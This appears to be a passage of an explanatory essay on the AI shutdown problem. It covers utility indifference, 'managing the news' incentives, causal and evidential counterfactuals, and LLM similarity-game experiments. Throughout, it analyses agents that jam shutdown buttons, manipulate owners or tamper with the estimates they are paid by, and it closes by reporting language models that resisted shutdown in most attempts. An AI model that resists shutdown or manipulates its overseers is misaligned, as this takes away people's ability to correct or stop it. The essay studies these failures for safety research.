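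This is roughly how an evidential reasoner would behave. Kundu and colleagues model it by treating the similarity score, b, as the probability that the other player will copy a change of plan. With the payoffs from the Kimi experiment, a player who expects mutual cooperation gets 1 by cooperating and 2 × (1 − b) by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting if b is at least one half. Many of the models' written explanations used similar reasoning. In them, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best choice for themselves, and seldom as the best for the players' total welfare.

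The remaining models were harder to classify. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, even 100%, and often reasoned that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, a pattern that no standard decision theory recommends. GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout.

Some models also responded to information that should have made no difference. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated after learning only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise and so gave no evidence about the other player's choice. An agent that makes the same mistake about the past could sacrifice something to perform an act that isn't evidence of the past event it wants. None of these experiments tested that directly, by giving a model an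 objective about a past event and a sacrifice it could make that was only a sign of that event.

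## Whether a goal can depend on a signal without giving the agent a reason to control it

Suppose an agent runs a factory, and a button in the owner's office switches its goal from production to shutting the machines down safely. Once the owner has pressed the button, the press is a past event that the agent can't undo. Before that, the agent may be able to cause or prevent the press, and it has a reason to do so if it expects more utility from one goal than from the other.

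Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study this problem in a three-step model. The agent takes action a₁, observes whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, and then takes action a₂. U_N is its normal utility function, and U_S rewards shutting down. The agent should shut down if the button is pressed and maximise U_N if it is not. It should neither prevent nor cause a press, and any helpers it builds should obey the button too.

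A fixed reward for shutting down rarely makes an agent's goal depend on a shutdown button without also giving the agent a reason to control the button. Suppose normal operation is worth 100 and there is a 50% chance that the owner will press the button. The agent can jam the button, which cuts the chance to 10%, or trick the owner into pressing it, which raises the chance to 90%. Either action lowers the value of normal operation to 95.

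| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Jam it | Trick the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 91.5 | 63.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 140 | 120 | 99.5 | 135.5 |

If the agent gets a reward of 100 when the button is pressed, it leaves the button alone only as long as normal operation is also worth 100. If a machine breaks down and the value of normal operation falls to 70, the agent will have an incentive to get somebody to press the button.

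### A payment that cancels the difference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed a reward that adjusts itself. He imagined an AI with explosives attached to it and a guard who would detonate them if it turned against people. An AI that wanted to survive would first take control of the explosives, but one that valued being blown up as highly as succeeding would have no reason to. The guard would then have a better chance of stopping it.

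Armstrong's design uses a random event, X, such as a quantum measurement that almost always lets the detonation signal through (X = 1) but occasionally blocks it (X = 0). Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Let U₁ be the average utility of those where X = 1, and U₀ the average where X = 0. The agent's original utility function, u, becomes a new one, v:

If X = 0: v = u

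If X = 1: v = u − U₁ + U₀

The adjusted utility v equals u, except that every world where X = 1 gets an extra U₀ − U₁. Here U₁ is the average of u over the worlds where X = 1, and U₀ is its average over the other worlds. The average of v is therefore U₀ in both groups. For example, if u averages 80 when the signal is blocked and 5 when there is an explosion, every world with an explosion gets an extra 75. The designers can make this adjustment without understanding what u rewards. Armstrong preferred a quantum event for X because its probability stays fixed. If the agent could become certain that X = 1, calculating U₀ would mean dividing zero by zero.

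### Compensation that depends on the press

Soares and colleagues apply a version of this idea to the button itself:

If nobody presses: U = U_N

If somebody presses: U = U_S + f(a₁)

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first term of f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Because f doesn't depend on a₂, the agent still does best by shutting down after a press. When it chooses a₁, its expected utility is E[U_N | no press; a₁] whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore chooses a₁ like an agent that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button. Jamming the button would lower its expected utility from 100 to 95, so the agent doesn't jam it.

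The flaw is that the agent can influence which worlds contain no press. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails. The coin then shows heads in every world without a press, so the formula values this plan at 10. The coin still lands tails half the time, but the compensation then raises the agent's expected utility to 10.

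Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", borrowing Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory. The agent acts as if committing to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. The incentive can be far stronger with a lottery. Suppose a $2 ticket has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning $1,000,000, so buying it loses $1.90 on average. If the agent also builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins, every world without a press contains a win. Under the formula, the plan is worth $999,998.

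A fixed weight for each outcome doesn't solve the problem. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers an agent that maximises

0.75 × E[U_N | no press] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press]

whatever the real chance of a press. If this agent arranges a press whenever its ticket loses, it acts as though it had a 75% chance of winning. The trick also works in reverse if the button switches between two goals that both benefit from money. The agent can arrange for the button to go down only if it wins, and block the owner from pressing it otherwise. It then acts as though it had a 25% chance of winning.

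These incentives could lead to harm. An agent that can't reach its shutdown button might commit itself to doing something destructive after any disappointment, so that people shut it down in those cases. If people tend to press the button after events that the agent considers very good news, it has an incentive to change those people.

### Setting the button instead of conditioning on it

The formula in *Corrigibility* uses an evidential counterfactual. It computes what would happen without a press using only the worlds where nobody presses, so the absence of a press counts as evidence about the coin or the ticket. In a causal counterfactual, an outside intervention sets the button to "not pressed" and leaves everything that happened earlier unchanged. The table gives the value of U_N under each method.

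| Plan | Evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 |
| Build an arm that presses on tails | 10 | 5, less the cost of the arm |
| Keep the $2 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a ticket and press unless it wins | 999,998 | −1.90 |

Under the causal method, the agent doesn't build the arm or buy the ticket. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help but left the details to later work.

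Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describes a way to make an agent's reward depend on a causal counterfactual. The owner presses a button to make the agent pursue goal R₁ instead of R₀. Very rarely, one quantum event presses the button automatically and another blocks it. The agent earns reward only in worlds where one of these events happens, with R₁ as its goal if the button was pressed automatically and R₀ if it was blocked. When the owner presses the button, the agent can't tell this from an automatic press, but it knows that the button wasn't blocked, so it pursues R₁ as the owner wanted. It has no reason to manipulate the owner, because nothing the owner does affects the quantum events.

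In an online exchange with another researcher, Armstrong corrected his earlier classification of the two methods. He concluded that the causal counterfactual is unbiased (his earlier word for unriggable) and uninfluenceable, while the evidential one is biased and influenceable.

A drawback of the causal method is that the agent behaves as if a real human press were impossible. Suppose the two quantum events are equally likely and the owner is walking towards the button. The agent knows that the button will probably go down, but it still devotes half its effort to preparing for a world where the owner presses it and nothing happens. People in that world would probably try to stop the agent some other way, so the agent has a reason to plan for their resistance or to manipulate them.

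Such an agent may also accept terrible bets. In a closely related design, the agent considers only the worlds where the signal from a pressed button fails to get through. It could promise a businessperson that it will have the button pressed, then offer a bet in which it hands over everything it owns if the signal gets through and the businessperson pays ten times as much if the signal fails. The agent treats the profit as certain, even if the real chance of failure is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

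Causal designs can also make an agent ignore warnings. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* presents a causal rule by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, and a commenter tests it on an example. An agent sees a coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. The button goes down if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button goes down, a staple is worth 2 if it doesn't, and anything else is worth nothing. An agent that follows the coin earns 2.5 on average. Olah and Taylor's rule treats the button as set by an outside intervention, so the coin is no evidence about it. An agent using the rule therefore always makes paperclips and earns 1.5 on average. Another commenter replied that the rule was working as intended, since the coin matters only through the button. But such an agent won't start a careful shutdown when it sees its owner coming to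 press the button.

Another weakness arises because the signal is distinct from the press it records. Suppose the button is certain to be pressed, and somebody asks the agent for 1 unit now, promising to pay it 2 units later only if the signal reads "not pressed". An agent that evaluates its normal goal as if the signal were set to "not pressed" expects to gain 1 unit, so it accepts and loses the 1 unit it paid. If the offer instead depends on whether people press the button, the agent can refuse it, because setting the signal doesn't change what people did.

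### Correcting the agent's probabilities

Armstrong later proposed a repair that changes the agent's probabilities instead of its payoffs. Let P be the ordinary probability that the second goal is the right one, given what has happened so far. The agent acts on a corrected probability, P′, which starts out equal to P. After each action, a, the correction works as follows:

P′(next) = P(next) + [P′(now) − E(P(next) | a)]

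The term in square brackets measures how far the action is expected to shift the result, and adding it cancels the shift. Suppose P and P′ both start at 0.5, and the agent can flatter the owner so that P will become either 0.9 or 0.7, with equal probability. The expected value of P is then 0.8, so the correction is −0.3. P′ becomes 0.6 or 0.4, which still averages 0.5, but the agent still learns from the owner's response.

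The correction can also produce invalid probabilities. Suppose flattery gives the owner an 80% chance of pressing the button, and P becomes 1 if the owner presses it and 0 if not. Subtracting 0.3 gives 0.7 or −0.3. Armstrong's method then picks the closest valid pair with the right average, which is 0.625 and 0.

This repair handles the lottery correctly. Suppose the two goals start out equally likely, and the agent arranges for the first to apply only if it wins a one-in-a-million lottery. The first goal gets all the weight if the agent wins, and the two goals get almost exactly half each if it loses. The agent still expects to win only one time in a million and bets accordingly.

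The drawback, which Armstrong acknowledged, is that an agent that has manipulated somebody may not follow exactly the goal people want. In the flattery example, the agent gives the owner's chosen goal a weight of only 62.5%, even though the owner has pressed the button. Armstrong expected this drawback to discourage manipulation in most cases, because an agent usually does better when people agree with its goal.

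### Bob's walk to Tower Bridge

A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post about the shutdown problem, recently restated utility indifference without quantum events. In the example, Bob is walking across London to Tower Bridge, and when he arrives he will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If the button is pressed, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and a device adjusts his pay to keep his expected total the same.

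Suppose Alice presses the button an hour before midnight, when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral. If she hadn't pressed it, he would have earned £40 at the bridge. He earns £30 at the cathedral, and the device adds £10 for the extra ten minutes of travel. Because the device makes the same calculation wherever he is, Bob has no reason to grab the transmitter, hide from Alice or try to influence her decision.

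Bob can't gain by managing the news either, because the device accounts for what has happened by the time the button is pressed. If an accident puts the bridge 45 minutes away, he will earn £15 there. Pressing the button would send him to the cathedral for £30, but the device would deduct £15. The same change removes the incentive to build the mechanical arm. After tails, normal operation is worth zero, so the compensation for a press should make the agent's total zero too.

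*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* shows what goes wrong without this update. A casino puts $50 in a red box and, depending on a coin toss, either $100 or nothing in a blue box. A player gets the red box if somebody presses a button within five minutes, and the blue box otherwise. At first the player doesn't care whether the button is pressed, but wants it pressed after learning that the blue box is empty.

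Because Bob is indifferent, he also doesn't prepare for Alice to press the button. Suppose he reaches a fork an hour before midnight, and Alice may press the button just after he chooses a road.

| Road | Minutes to bridge | Minutes to cathedral | Pay without a press | Pay after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20 | 30 | £40 | £30 + £10 = £40 |
| Between the two | 21 | 22 | £39 | £38 + £1 = £39 |

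The second road saves eight minutes if Alice presses and adds one minute otherwise, so it is better for her whenever the chance of a press is above one in nine. Bob takes the direct road even if he is certain that she will press, because any time he saves on the way to the cathedral reduces his compensation by the same amount.

Armstrong's 2017 paper considers a compromise in which the agent keeps a small share of what it expects to earn from the second goal. In his model, the goal changes at a fixed time. An agent that keeps no share doesn't mind replacing itself with a program that pursues only the first goal. One that keeps a share has a reason to preserve its later behaviour, but may sacrifice some of the first goal. The compromise works less well with a button. If Bob kept a fifth of his cathedral earnings and was certain of a press, he would expect £46 on the direct road and £46.60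 on the other, so he would prepare. But he would earn more after a press than without one, so he would want Alice to press.

### Who calculates the compensation

The London design moves the problem from the button to the device's estimates. Suppose Bob knows about the accident and the device doesn't. He earns £15 if he continues to the bridge. If he presses the button, he gets £30 at the cathedral plus £10 that the device wrongly adds, so he earns £25 more by pressing.

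Researchers discussed a similar case in examining Armstrong's earlier proposals. An agent builds a helper and then goes to sleep. The helper receives between 1 and 10 units of material, each number equally likely, and makes a paperclip from each unit, for an average of 5.5. The agent programs the helper to press the button if it gets 5 units or fewer. When it doesn't press the button, the helper makes an average of 8 paperclips. The sleeping agent doesn't know how much material the helper got, so the agent's compensation for a press is also 8. Armstrong replied that his own version bases the compensation on rare cases where a press has no effect. The helper averages 3 paperclips in those cases, so the overall value is (3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5, and the agent gains nothing from the scheme.

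An agent could also corrupt the estimates directly. Each minute Bob adds to the device's estimate for the cathedral earns him an extra £1 after a press. The commenter suggests that someone who knows everything that happened could calculate the payment afterwards. That would solve the problem if such a person existed, but a real accountant would have to rely on maps, traffic logs and location data, which Bob might be able to alter.

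Some simple learning algorithms avoid these difficulties. According to Arbital, Orseau and Armstrong showed that a standard Q-learning agent doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, because it values each situation by the best action available there, even if somebody then forces it to do nothing. A related algorithm, Sarsa, learns from the actions it takes, so it can learn to avoid interruptions, but a small correction prevents this. The result probably doesn't extend to more capable agents, according to Arbital. Q-learning ignores interruptions because it has no way to represent them, whereas an agent that understood its situation would know what an interruption meant.

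### The narrow problem and the wider one

The commenter claims that the London design fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two goals at any moment without giving the agent a reason to control the switch. This is correct if the device has all of Bob's information and he can't tamper with it. MIRI, the research institute that employed three of *Corrigibility*'s four authors, had a larger problem in mind. It ran workshops on the subject with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a good solution. The post the commenter was answering cites these workshops as the main reason MIRI is confident that the problem is hard. Another commenter objects that *Corrigibility* considers only agents that maximise expected utility, so the failures it describes may be little evidence about other designs.

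Bob's lack of preparation is one reason to call the wider problem open. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery stop safely after a press would take some extra effort. The agent won't make any, however low a value U_S gives to machinery that can't stop, because the compensation offsets any loss after a press. Arbital traces this to the minus sign in front of U_S and gives the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

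Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, review several attempts to do better. Taylor's 2016 design, causal indifference, evaluates the agent's plans by setting the instruction from outside. The agent then prepares for each possible instruction and avoids building helpers that can't be shut down. But it has no incentive to ensure that the human is properly informed, so the human might never learn of a reason to press the button. Carey and Everitt concluded that no existing algorithm gave a system an incentive to accept correction in every plausible toy example. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found that a naive form of indifference could also give an agent a reason to avoid situations where the button might be pressed.

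Carey and Everitt list three conditions that together guarantee an agent won't harm its user on average, and making the agent indifferent to the shutdown button doesn't guarantee any of them. The agent must shut down when asked, and the user must ask whenever letting it continue would be worse than stopping it. Shutting it down must also do no harm on average, because an agent could otherwise make itself indispensable.

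Even "shut down" is hard to define. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything it has built could keep the agent running for days. Bob's second goal is much easier to define, because Alice knows exactly where she wants him to go.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether arguments that the problem is hard show that AI poses a catastrophic risk. One goal may give an agent reason to avoid shutdown, but the agent may also care about human welfare or wishes, so the arguments have to show that it would still resist shutdown when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe. Thorstad also argues that existing technical solutions make agents perform much worse. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) takes the more common view that there are theoretical reasons to expect the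 problem to be hard, because avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal.

Experiments on language models are consistent with both positions. Thorstad reviews a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of attempts. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply, so much of it may have come from unclear instructions. None of these models had a compensating reward, so the results don't test utility indifference.
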